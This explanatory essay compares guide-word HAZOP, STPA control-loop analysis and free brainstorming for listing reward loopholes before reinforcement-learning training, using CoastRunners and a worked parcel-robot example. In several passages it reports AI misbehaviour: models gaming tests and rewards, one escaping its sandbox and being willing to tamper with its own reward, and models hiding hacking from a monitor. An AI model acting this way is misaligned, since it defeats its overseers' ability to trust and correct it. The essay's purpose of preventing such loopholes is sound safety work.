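# Comparing structured and unstructured methods for enumerating reward loopholes

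## Reward loopholes and what it means to list them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a warehouse, a video game or a set of programming problems, and receives a number in return. Over time, it gradually shifts towards whatever behaviour brings the largest total. The reward function is the rule that calculates this number from what the agent does, or from what sensors and tests record of it. In programming, the reward function is often little more than a batch of tests, with points for code that passes them.

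A reward loophole is a defect in a reward function that lets a system score well without achieving the intended outcome. An exploit is a concrete behaviour that uses a reward loophole. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as an everyday practical problem as well as a safety concern. Designers can look for loopholes before training by studying the reward function and listing ways it might go wrong. They can follow a fixed procedure or have a few knowledgeable people brainstorm together. It isn't obvious which method finds more of the loopholes that matter.

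### The CoastRunners boat

The best-known reward loophole comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that the company trained on the game. Most people who play it try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

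The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was still 20 per cent higher than that of human players. The loophole was that the score rewarded hitting targets that reappeared, and the exploit was circling to hit them repeatedly.

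DeepMind (2020) classed the target points as a shaping reward, which is a small reward given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based reward adds points when the agent moves to a better position and subtracts the same number when it moves back, so a closed loop earns nothing. The target points were not potential-based, since the boat earned points on every lap of its loop.

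Even a careful reader could easily have missed this from the scoring rule alone, because the rule does not mention that targets reappear. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, concludes that designers have to analyse the reward together with the whole environment, because the agent would probably not have learned to circle with a different layout of targets or no lagoon. It also reports a similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some of those units regrow their shields, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and then shoot them down again.

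Both loopholes look easy to spot now, but that is weak evidence that they were easy to spot beforehand. OpenAI's researchers knew their field and had access to the game, yet they still included it in an internal benchmark.

### A parcel robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a queue to a delivery bay, where a scanner reads their barcodes. The designer's reward function gives the robot +10 whenever the scanner reads a barcode, −0.1 for every time step, and −5 whenever the robot's contact sensor trips. An episode, meaning one complete attempt, ends after 500 steps or when the queue is empty.

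Suppose the robot does its job, taking 25 steps to deliver each parcel. It delivers 20 parcels in 500 steps and touches nothing else. Now suppose it picks up a single parcel and waves it past the scanner every 4 steps.

| Behaviour | Barcode reads | Reward for reads | Cost of time | Return | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering | 20 | 200 | −50 | 150 | 20 |
| Waving one parcel | 125 | 1,250 | −50 | 1,200 | 0 |

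The return is the total reward over the episode, and waving earns eight times as much as working. The rule for ending an episode does not stop the waving, because a robot that never delivers anything never empties the queue.

Each term of this reward function looks sensible on its own. The function rewards a read at the bay, slightly penalises wasted time and penalises a collision more. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts designing rewards and found that they typically reasoned this way, by weighing how good each action was in each situation. But training maximises the sum of rewards over the episode, so a small reward that the agent can collect 125 times outweighs everything else. The parcel robot's designer valued each event correctly but didn't consider how often it could happen.

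Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalize the idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare the true reward function, which captures what the designer wants, with the proxy, which the designer writes down. They call the proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. If the parcel robot's true reward is the number of parcels delivered, its proxy is hackable, because switching from delivering to waving raises the proxy return from 150 to 1,200 and lowers the true return from 20 to zero.

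Their main result is that hardly any proxy is unhackable. When the agent may follow any policy (a rule for choosing actions), including policies that choose partly at random, two reward functions that really differ can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of those frequencies. If two such directions differ, some change of behaviour raises the expected return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. Asking only whether a reward function has a loophole is therefore close to useless. A designer needs to know which loopholes there are, how much reward they give and whether training is likely to reach them.

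### Findings and methods

A finding is one item that a person, team or model writes down as a possible loophole, before anyone has checked it. Three findings for the parcel robot show how differently they can turn out:

- The robot might scan one parcel repeatedly. The table above confirms it.
- The robot might stand still to avoid collisions. That returns −50, far worse than delivering, so nothing in training would favour it.
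- The robot might bump into things to save time. In an episode that runs its full 500 steps, 25 steps are worth one delivery, or 10 points, so each step saved is worth 0.4. A collision costs 5. The robot therefore gains by hitting an obstacle whenever the way round would take more than 12 extra steps. Whether this is a defect depends on what the obstacle is, and on whether the designer meant to forbid collisions or only to discourage them.

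One loophole can also support several exploits. If the designer rewards only the first read of each barcode, the robot can no longer earn reward by waving the same parcel at the scanner repeatedly. But it can still scan each parcel once and drop it on the floor, because the reward is still for reads, not the deliveries the designer wanted.

None of these checks needed a training run, and some far more complicated systems can also be checked without one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the reward functions for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a public set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 trained policies, 9 scored above 75 per cent on those rewards, and human raters judged the movements of all 9 unnatural. The researchers then wrote two behaviours by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and these reached comparable scores.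 The defect therefore lay in the reward functions, and anyone with a simulator could have confirmed it without training a policy.

Methods for producing findings fall into two broad families, structured methods and free brainstorming. A structured method fixes in advance which parts of the target to examine and which prompts to apply to each. Free brainstorming means listing possible loopholes with no prescribed prompts, order or division of the target into parts.

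The main structured candidates are guide words, control-loop analysis and checklists. With guide words, as in the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies generic prompts such as "more", "early" or "other than" to each element of a design. Applying "more" to "the scanner reads a barcode" quickly raises the question of whether there could be more reads than parcels. In control-loop analysis, as in systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team draws the system as controllers, actions and feedback, and asks when each action would be unsafe. Here that would draw attention to the scanner, which is the training process's only evidence that a delivery took place. With a checklist, the team starts from exploits that other systems have already found. A team that remembers the CoastRunners boat and the StarCraft shields will check every new reward function for rewarded events that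 the agent can trigger repeatedly.

The fourth approach is free brainstorming. What-If reviews, in which people ask "what if" questions about a design, are similar. The distinction between structured and unstructured methods is not perfectly clear. A checklist is a structured method if reviewers apply it to each term of the reward in turn, but little more than a warm-up if they skim it before an open discussion.

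### Why list loopholes before training

The obvious alternative is to train the agent and see what it does. This is reasonable for a boat in a video game, where nobody gets hurt. It is also how reward design usually proceeds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the standard loop as proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating its behaviour and revising the reward.

One weakness of the loop is that somebody has to notice the exploit. On a chart of training reward, the waving robot looks successful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises designers to log measures of real task success separately from the reward. Counting delivered parcels, for example, would reveal the exploit. But designers have to choose these measures beforehand, and a list of what might go wrong helps a lot with that choice.

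It is also hard to predict when a model will start exploiting a loophole. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which language models solved programming problems with a known loophole left open. In one version, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own easy test function. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts were hacks. Models that cheated more at the start did not necessarily reach onset sooner, and repeated runs of the same training recipe reached it at different times. Seeing little or no hacking early in training is therefore weak evidence that a reward function is sound.

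Discovering loopholes late also wastes time and work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company threw away three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. Among other things, the model had learned to pile up disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

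The damage from a loophole can also spread beyond the task that contains it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulated tests afterwards, the model broke out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), attacked simulated infrastructure and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It had misbehaved less before this training. Training only on flawed environments is an extreme case, and Anthropic was testing its own product, so the size of the effect in ordinary training remains uncertain. Still, fixing a reward function does not by itself undo what a model has already learned from it.

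Penalising exploits as they appear may not work. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to hide their hacking from a monitor that was part of their reward.

Listing loopholes in advance also has limits. Deng and colleagues argue that as environments become more complex and closer to the real world, it gets harder to assume that designers can fix every loophole beforehand. They propose leaving the loopholes in place and choosing training recipes that delay the hacking. At Anthropic, staff were producing environments faster than the review system could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Because reviewers can dismiss correct warnings, a method that lists three real loopholes among two hundred implausible ones may do less good than a short list that somebody reads. Listing is therefore best treated as an addition to monitoring,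 and its value depends on what a team gets for the hours it puts in.

### Why the choice of method is an empirical question

There are plausible arguments for and against each approach. A procedure makes people examine parts they would otherwise skip, but it may also tire them and produce a lot of trivial entries. Free discussion lets experts go straight to what worries them, which works well if they worry about the right things. A checklist passes on lessons from experience, but its readers may miss anything new. We can't determine from these arguments alone how many loopholes a real team would find.

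*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for systems in which a language model writes and revises reward functions. Some came from published methods and others were the researchers' own ideas. Only four clearly helped, and several that the researchers had expected to help did not. Because these choices concerned how to write better rewards, the results don't directly apply to guide words or brainstorming, but they suggest that a sensible rationale from experienced people is weak evidence that a technique works.

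Experimenters can compare structured and unstructured methods by giving comparable teams the same reward function and the same number of hours, and having each team use a different method. They then check how many of each team's findings are real loopholes and how many real loopholes the team missed. This design isn't specific to AI. Safety engineers and software inspectors had to choose between the same kinds of method long before AI researchers did, and they have run similar trials.

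## The case for guide words

Guide words come from the chemical industry. In the early 1960s Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British manufacturer, looked at how different parts of the company reviewed new plant designs. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a UK Ministry of Defence guidance page, ICI concluded that the quality of a review depended too heavily on who was in the team. It asked its specialists in method study, the analysis of how people carry out a job, to devise a formal technique, which became the hazard and operability study (HAZOP).

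The first recognisable HAZOP examined the design of a phenol plant. Accounts of the study's date range from 1963 to 1965. Three people met three days a week for four months, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016). The idea came from Ken Gee, a production manager, who borrowed a procedure that ICI used to question management decisions. Flavell-While reports in *Trevor Kletz* that the study found many hazards and operating problems that nobody would otherwise have foreseen. ICI had good reason to persist. In *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, Crawley (2018) recalls one plant of the period that took about three years to reach full capacity and another that closed for good within six months of starting up. Other companies took up the method after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974.

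Engineering companies already had construction codes and safety reviews, but Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical reference work, points out that these relied on the analysis of past events. A code can therefore only cover failures that have already happened. A generic prompt such as "more pressure" applies even to a vessel that nobody has built before, and it makes the team consider a question they might not have thought of. Lihou claims in *Hazard & Operability Studies* that a team working this way has a good chance of finding problems never previously seen in that type of plant.

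Crawley describes a 1984 HAZOP of drilling on the Clyde oil platform, which showed that a large inflow of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a degasser, the device that separates gas from drilling mud. The designers made the seal deeper. On the Deepwater Horizon rig, which had an off-the-shelf degasser, gas did blow out the seal and escaped into the drilling area. Crawley is an advocate choosing his best case, and the example doesn't show how many hazards the same studies missed, but it does illustrate the kind of success HAZOP is meant to produce.

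### How a study works

The procedure has five main steps:

1. The leader divides the design into sections. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, advises making them small enough that the team misses no deviation and large enough to keep the workload bearable.
2. The team states the intention of a section, meaning what the designers want it to do.
3. The team takes one parameter, such as flow, and combines it with each guide word in turn. "No" plus "flow" gives the deviation "no flow".
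4. For each deviation, the team looks for possible causes, works out the consequences and notes any existing safeguards.
5. If the safeguards look inadequate, the team recommends an action. It records the result and moves on.

ASEMS gives a worked example of transferring fuel from a tanker to a ship. "Reverse flow" prompts the team to ask how fuel could run backwards, and they realise it could siphon out when somebody disconnects the hose at the ship. The existing safeguard is for an operator to close a valve by hand before the hose is disconnected. The team recommends a non-return valve.

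Lihou also advises teams to work out the consequences as if the safeguards didn't exist. Otherwise a team may see that an alarm would warn of a valve closing by mistake, write "minimal consequences" and never discover that the operator would have three minutes to prevent a possible fire.

The international standard is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), usually known by its number, IEC 61882. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, reproduce its worksheet and list seven basic guide words, with further ones for timing and order:

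| Guide word | Meaning | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| NO | None of the intention happens | No flow during production |
| MORE | A quantity is too high | Temperature above the design value |
| LESS | A quantity is too low | Pressure below normal |
| AS WELL AS | Something extra happens | Other valves close at the same time |
| PART OF | Only some of the intention happens | Only part of the system shuts down |
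| REVERSE | The opposite happens | Back-flow during a shutdown |
| OTHER THAN | Something else happens instead | Liquid in the gas piping |
| EARLY, LATE | The timing is wrong | A valve opens too soon |
| BEFORE, AFTER | A step happens out of order | Heating starts before mixing |

### Guide words on the parcel robot

The parcel robot's reward function divides naturally into four elements, each with its own intention:

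- Scan event: the scanner reads each parcel once, when the robot delivers it.
- Step penalty: each time step costs 0.1 points, so that the robot doesn't waste time.
- Contact signal: each collision costs 5 points.
- End of episode: the episode stops once the robot has delivered every parcel, or after 500 steps.

The wording of these intentions strongly affects which loopholes the designer finds. If the designer had written "the robot earns as many reads as possible", extra reads would look like success, and applying the guide word MORE would not reveal a loophole.

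In the table below, a dash means that the combination makes no sense or leads to nothing worth writing down.

| Guide word | Scan event | Step penalty | Contact signal | End of episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | Robot leaves behind parcels whose labels won't scan | – | Robot hits things with a part that has no sensor | – |
| MORE | Robot scans one parcel twice, or 125 times | – | – | – |
| LESS | Repeat: fewer reads than parcels, because of bad labels | Repeat: waving a parcel costs 0.4 per read and earns 10 | Robot hits an obstacle because going round costs more | – |
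| AS WELL AS | Robot flings the parcel past the scanner and breaks it | – | – | – |
| PART OF | Robot scans a parcel, then drops it on the floor | – | Robot pushes an obstacle along and pays for one contact | – |
| REVERSE | Robot takes delivered parcels out and scans them again | Sign error in the code pays for delay | Sign error in the code pays for collisions | – |
| OTHER THAN | Scanner reads a barcode that is not on a parcel | – | Robot hits things with the parcel it is holding | – |
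| EARLY | Repeat: scanner reads a parcel outside the bay, and robot drops it there | – | – | Robot empties the queue without delivering |
| LATE | – | – | – | Robot leaves parcels in the queue so that it can keep scanning |
| BEFORE | – | – | – | Episode ends before the last parcel reaches the bay |
| AFTER | – | – | – | – |

Of the 44 combinations, 26 yield nothing and 3 repeat an earlier entry, which leaves 15 different findings. In a full study, the team would expand each finding into a worksheet row. For MORE on the scan event, the cause is that the reward function rewards every read, even of a barcode that has already earned a reward. The consequence is a return of 1,200 with nothing delivered. The only safeguard is the 500-step limit, and the obvious action is to reward each barcode only once.

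The other findings vary in quality. Both sign errors can be checked in a minute by reading the code. It is worth checking the bay for stray barcodes, because a label on a shelf might let the robot earn reward without touching a parcel.

For the EARLY entry at the end of the episode, suppose the queue holds 30 parcels and the robot can tip one onto the floor every 2 steps. It then ends the episode after 60 steps with a return of −6. Delivering returns 150, so a competent robot gains nothing by doing this. But standing still returns −50, so training could steer a robot that hasn't yet learned to deliver towards tipping out the queue.

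The guide word BEFORE exposes a bug in the rule for ending an episode. The queue is empty as soon as the robot lifts the last parcel, so the episode ends while the robot is still holding it. The robot gains nothing by this, but it isn't what the designer intended.

A team could have made all of these findings without having heard of the CoastRunners boat. But the waving exploit was already familiar, so its appearance in the table is only weak evidence that a team new to it would find it.

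### Uses on software and machine learning

A reward function is a piece of software, and engineers have adapted guide words to software before. Teikari describes a Korean project that analysed the protection system of a nuclear reactor, which has to shut the reactor down when a measurement goes out of range. The analysts replaced the single guide words with phrases such as "wrong constant value" and "unexpected input signal", which gave them 20 questions to ask about each of 19 software modules. In the module for low coolant flow, they found that the program cancelled an advance warning every time it appeared. They also found an error in the shutdown logic, which relied on an out-of-date value. Both were defects in program logic, so they are more similar to reward loopholes than physical faults such as leaking pipes are.

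In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) applied guide words to an underwater robot that uses a learned vision system to find a dock. They divided the design into three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the model, and the model's internal layers. They redefined some guide words for model development, so that MORE and LESS refer to amounts of data, and PART OF refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They traced poor accuracy to labelling mistakes and missing data, and listed deliberate contamination of the training data as a threat. The wider project also uses reinforcement learning to plan the robot's movements, but the paper covers only perception. This single case suggests that engineers can adapt guide words to machine learning, but not that guide words find more than other methods.

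Related work also does not cover the reward function. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) combines HAZOP with fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) applies guide words to what people and robots do together. *RL-STPA* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning, but it builds on control-loop analysis and starts from a trained agent. The case for using guide words on reward functions therefore rests mainly on analogy with plants and software.

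### Objections and replies

Practitioners complain that HAZOP is tedious. Crawley recalls that in the 1980s teams tended to apply every guide word to a parameter even when the result was meaningless, and members grew so used to this that they often challenged omissions. Lihou's example of a meaningless combination is "no temperature", which would be absolute zero. Crawley also warns that a team can tire in under five minutes, after which the leader may as well stop the session.

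The usual remedy is for the leader to choose the sensible combinations beforehand. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), a white paper from a process-safety consultancy, notes that leaders are now expected to do this under the standard, and adds that the team should be free to suggest others. Lihou saves time by recording all the unproductive guide words for a parameter in a single entry. In *HAZOP Failure* (2013), Feltoe would let teams skip functionally identical equipment and agree at the outset to ignore certain very unlikely failures, but he rejects any quick "mini" HAZOP. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) instead uses a list of prompts with "what if" questions.

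Some of these shortcuts are riskier for a reward function than for a plant. Engineers can reasonably ignore a plant failure that would need a string of coincidences, because pumps don't fail on purpose. But training reinforces whatever behaviour is rewarded, so an event that would hardly ever happen by chance can become the agent's main activity. A leader thinking only of parcels could easily strike out OTHER THAN for the scan event.

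Duplicate entries are a smaller problem. Qi and colleagues see some use in them. The hazard "erratic trajectory" came up in several parts of their design, and they take this as a sign that it may occur more often and deserve priority. That inference is doubtful for the parcel robot, where bad labels appear under both NO and LESS because the two words overlap, not because the problem is more serious. Duplicates do inflate a simple count of findings, so anyone comparing methods has to merge them first.

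A more serious weakness is that HAZOP considers one deviation at a time. ASEMS lists the focus on single failures as a disadvantage, and Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* lists compound and repeated deviations among the method's difficulties. With the parcel robot, leaving parcels in the queue raises the score only if the robot can also scan one parcel repeatedly. Similarly, the step penalty does little to discourage wasted time, because the robot loses 50 points in every 500-step episode whether it works or idles. A team would see this only by considering the step penalty together with the end of the episode.

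Defenders reply that a good team follows each cause and consequence through the whole design, and that fault trees can cover combinations. Crawley describes investigators who ran a HAZOP on the drawings of two linked water tanks after one had collapsed. One guide word led a team member to realise that water trapped in the vent line could create a vacuum. But Crawley says a HAZOP would "probably not" have identified this beforehand. The problem is easier for a small reward function, since four elements form only six pairs and a team could discuss each one. However, crossing all 11 guide words within every pair would give 726 combinations, making the exercise tedious again.

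The results also depend on how the team divides the design into elements. Primatech's white paper notes that a study can only consider parts that appear in the drawings or other documents. The parcel robot's four elements leave out the position of the scanner and the layout of the bay, either of which could create an exploit. The standard partly addresses this problem by adding general prompts such as "access" and "maintenance" and finishing with a common-sense check against a checklist. A reward designer could likewise add the scanner, the queue and the bay as elements, but the guide words don't prompt the designer to do so. ICI wanted reviews that depended less on the people in the team, but HAZOP still depends on their judgment about what counts as an element.

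## The case for analysing the control loop

A HAZOP team divides a design into pieces and then asks what could go wrong with each. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team starts with the outcomes that the system's owners want to avoid, and then studies how the parts control and inform one another. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA with John Thomas.

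### Losses without failures

The main argument for STPA is that many accidents happen even though every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it landed. Sensors on its legs reported touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about these signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them. The programmers had also chosen to start the landing software early to even out the load on the processor. So although no component had broken, the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

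Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes a similar problem in the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant. An automatic system closed to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, but this also trapped gas in the reactor as the pressure rose.

Leveson argues that traditional methods miss such problems because they search for failures, or for deviations that lead to failures. Software rarely fails the way a pump does. It usually causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. She blames wrong or incomplete assumptions about the system, and conditions the developers never provided for.

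Reward loopholes fit this description well. When the parcel robot waves one parcel at the scanner, the scanner reads the barcode correctly, the reward computation correctly adds ten points, and the training algorithm correctly reinforces the behaviour that earned them. The designer wrongly assumed that one read meant one delivery. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar mistake by a car-hire firm, which fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry always move with their engines off, so the device disabled the hire cars and brought a ferry service to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

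The argument is stronger against failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how components fail, than against HAZOP. HAZOP's guide word MORE exposed the waving exploit even though nothing had failed. But STPA depends less than HAZOP on how the designer phrases the intention of each element, because the team states the unwanted outcomes for the system as a whole.

The accidents are also weaker evidence for STPA than they look. At Moerdijk, everyone believed that the chemical used to warm the reactor would not react with the catalyst. An STPA team that shared this belief could easily have missed the danger too. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA has found more than older methods in every comparison. Leveson also cites a trial at a fertilizer plant, but concedes that very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP exist.

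### From accident model to procedure

STPA is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, its internal picture of the state of the process. Accidents happen when these controls don't keep the system within safe limits. This can happen because a component fails, but also because feedback is missing, the process model is wrong, or two controllers send conflicting commands.

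A training run is a control loop of this kind. The training algorithm is the controller, the robot's policy is the controlled process, and the reward is the feedback. Many training algorithms also estimate how much reward each behaviour will bring, and these estimates are their closest equivalent to a process model. In the parcel robot's case, they are estimates of points, which don't show where the parcels are.

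**Step 1: define losses and hazards.** A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas advise teams to keep to about seven to ten hazards at most and not to name components in them, because naming a cause this early makes other causes easy to overlook. For the parcel robot, two losses and two hazards are enough:

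- L-1: Parcels do not reach the bay.
- L-2: Somebody is hurt, or goods are damaged.
- H-1: The robot earns reward for a parcel that does not end up in the bay (leads to L-1).
- H-2: The robot hits people or objects hard enough to do harm (leads to L-2).

The team inverts each hazard to get a constraint. H-1 becomes the constraint that the robot must earn nothing for a parcel unless the parcel ends up in the bay.

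The second step is to draw the control structure. The diagram shows controllers above the things they control, with downward arrows for control actions and upward arrows for feedback. The table below gives the same information, assuming the robot steers by camera.

| Controller | Control actions | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Writes the reward function; starts and stops training | Training algorithm | Chart of average return |
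| Training algorithm | Changes the policy | Robot | Reward at each time step |
| Robot | Picks up, carries, presents and releases parcels | Parcels | Camera images |

The scanner and the reward computation lie on the feedback path from the parcels to the training algorithm. The scanner turns a barcode into a signal, and the reward computation combines that signal with the time penalty and the contact sensor's reading into a number.

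In step 3, the team identifies unsafe control actions by considering four ways each control action could lead to a hazard. The controller may fail to give it, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too late or too soon.

| Control action | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot presents a parcel to the scanner | Robot leaves behind a parcel with a bad label | Robot presents a parcel it has already delivered | Robot presents the parcel before reaching the bay | Robot keeps waving the parcel for 125 reads |
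| Robot releases a parcel | Robot keeps hold of a parcel after the scan | Robot drops the parcel outside the bay | Robot lets go too early and the parcel breaks | – |
| Training algorithm reinforces a trip | No reinforcement for delivering a parcel with a bad label | Reinforcement for a trip that left the parcel on the floor | Reinforcement at the scan, before the release | – |
| Designer stops training | Designer lets the robot go on waving | Designer stops a robot that is learning to deliver | Designer stops the waving only after days of training | – |

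Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe control action belongs to one of them. The proof doesn't guarantee that a team will list every unsafe control action of each type.

Teams using STPA are also supposed to record an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, because the method is a worst-case analysis. This suits reward functions, since training can make a rare event common if it earns enough reward.

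In step 4, the team derives causal scenarios by asking why each unsafe control action might happen. The controller may break down, its decision rule may be flawed, or another controller may send it a bad command. The controller's process model may also be wrong because feedback is false, late, misread or missing. The team also asks why a correct control action might not take effect.

### Nothing reports the release

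If the designer has dealt with the waving by rewarding only the first read of each barcode, someone reading the formula could easily conclude that the problem is solved.

An STPA team would still have to explain how the training algorithm could reinforce a trip that left the parcel on the floor. To do so, the team would trace the feedback to the parcels. The reward computation receives a signal that a barcode passed in front of the scanner, but no signal showing whether or where the robot let go of the parcel. The camera may show the parcel falling to the floor, but its images go to the robot, not to the reward computation.

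The robot can earn more reward by exploiting this gap. Suppose that dropping a parcel beside the scanner, instead of placing it in the bay, saves 5 of the 25 steps in a delivery. In 500 steps the robot can then scan 25 parcels instead of 20, if the queue is long enough. Its return rises from 150 to 200, but no parcels reach the bay. A designer who logged barcode reads as a separate check on the reward would see the count rise and think the robot was improving.

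Leveson and Thomas list this kind of cause. A sensor may measure the wrong condition, or give a correct but misleading reading, as when locked wheels show zero speed on an aircraft that is still sliding. The obvious remedy is to put a sensor in the bay, such as a weight plate, and give reward only when a parcel rests on it and the gripper is open. The team then has to repeat the analysis with the new sensor included, because the robot might be able to press the plate with its arm.

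However, the guide word PART OF had already led to the same exploit. Analysing the control loop also shows why the exploit earns reward and where a new sensor would stop it.

Tracing the contact signal back in the same way reveals a loophole missing from the guide-word table. The sensor detects contact, but not what the robot touched or how hard. The robot loses 5 points whether it brushes against a box or crashes into a person, so if it saves time by hitting obstacles, it has no reason to slow down first. A HAZOP team could have found this loophole by reading MORE as "a harder impact", so it is weak evidence that STPA finds more loopholes than HAZOP.

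For security work, Leveson and Thomas also ask whether an adversary could fake, block or alter the feedback. This question is useful even though a robot in training isn't hostile, because it leads the analyst directly to the stray barcode on a shelf.

### Applications to machine learning

Researchers have applied STPA to several AI systems, though mostly to products and organisations rather than reward functions. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) considered FMEA and STPA as tools for responsible machine learning. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both to the development of text-to-image models.

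In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) carried out STPA on three systems: a regression model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin system, the lead author met two reinforcement learning researchers every month for eight months. For the storyboard study, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. The three studies produced nine control diagrams.

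The insulin system is the most similar to the parcel robot, but the unsafe control action Rismani and colleagues describe for it, a pump that doesn't release the required dose, is an ordinary malfunction, not a reward loophole. They did find one type of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which retraining or wider use makes a system's capabilities change faster than its safeguards.

To check the findings, the lead author compared the hazards with published research and consulted experts, and the co-authors reviewed each analysis. Rismani and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check. It could have removed implausible hazards, but it couldn't show how many real ones the analysis had missed.

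*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines a published outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the outline, an AI company uses a language-model agent for its own research without assuming that the agent is trustworthy. Mylius took one of 18 hazards, the agent sending confidential data outside the company, and worked through four unsafe control actions. Their causes ranged from software bugs to commercial pressure. In one scenario, which closely resembles the parcel robot's missing report, the system sends a command to clear the agent's memory, but nothing confirms that the memory is clear.

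Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. But the study had no comparison team using an unstructured method, and Mylius reports no independent check of the findings. The outline was also not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was a fairly easy test. Mylius proposes a better test, in which a company would run STPA on a real system, compare the results with those of its current methods and record the cost.

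### Training, diagrams and paperwork

Mylius estimates that someone working in system safety would need a few weeks to learn STPA, but few reward designers have that background. Rismani and colleagues wrote a guideline with templates and a worked example because machine-learning practitioners can find STPA's original terms difficult.

In reply to complaints about cost, Mylius cites a pilot at Google. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Thomas co-wrote the account of the pilot, and defects are easier to link to incidents in hindsight.

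Leveson complains that published studies often compare expert HAZOP teams with STPA beginners. If so, those studies underestimate what experts can do with STPA, but they may still be a fair guide to what a machine-learning team would get out of its first attempt at it.

A more fundamental objection is that the results depend on the diagram. Leveson and Thomas reply that a team can start with a single controller, control action and controlled process, and add detail as the analysis exposes gaps. They also argue that mislabelling an arrow rarely matters. A team that draws a control action as feedback will skip it in step 3 but should find the same problem when it considers missing feedback in step 4.

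This addresses mislabelling well, but omission less convincingly. Rismani and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning agent as a controller whose decision rule is its reward model. Someone who draws the parcel robot this way will check whether the rule is right, but may overlook what the scanner leaves out. Leveson and Thomas also acknowledge that control diagrams don't usually capture physical layout, which is a serious limitation for reward functions. A diagram of controllers and signals would not have shown the lagoon in CoastRunners. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several different analysts do the analysis and comparing their lists, which multiplies the effort.

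The output can also be very long. The table of unsafe control actions above has 13 entries. Rismani and colleagues suggest in their guideline that each will typically yield at least two to five scenarios, so a reward function with three terms would produce roughly 26 to 65 scenarios. Mylius's control actions are numbered up to at least 24. If each had one unsafe control action of each of the four types, the same range would give 192 to 480 scenarios.

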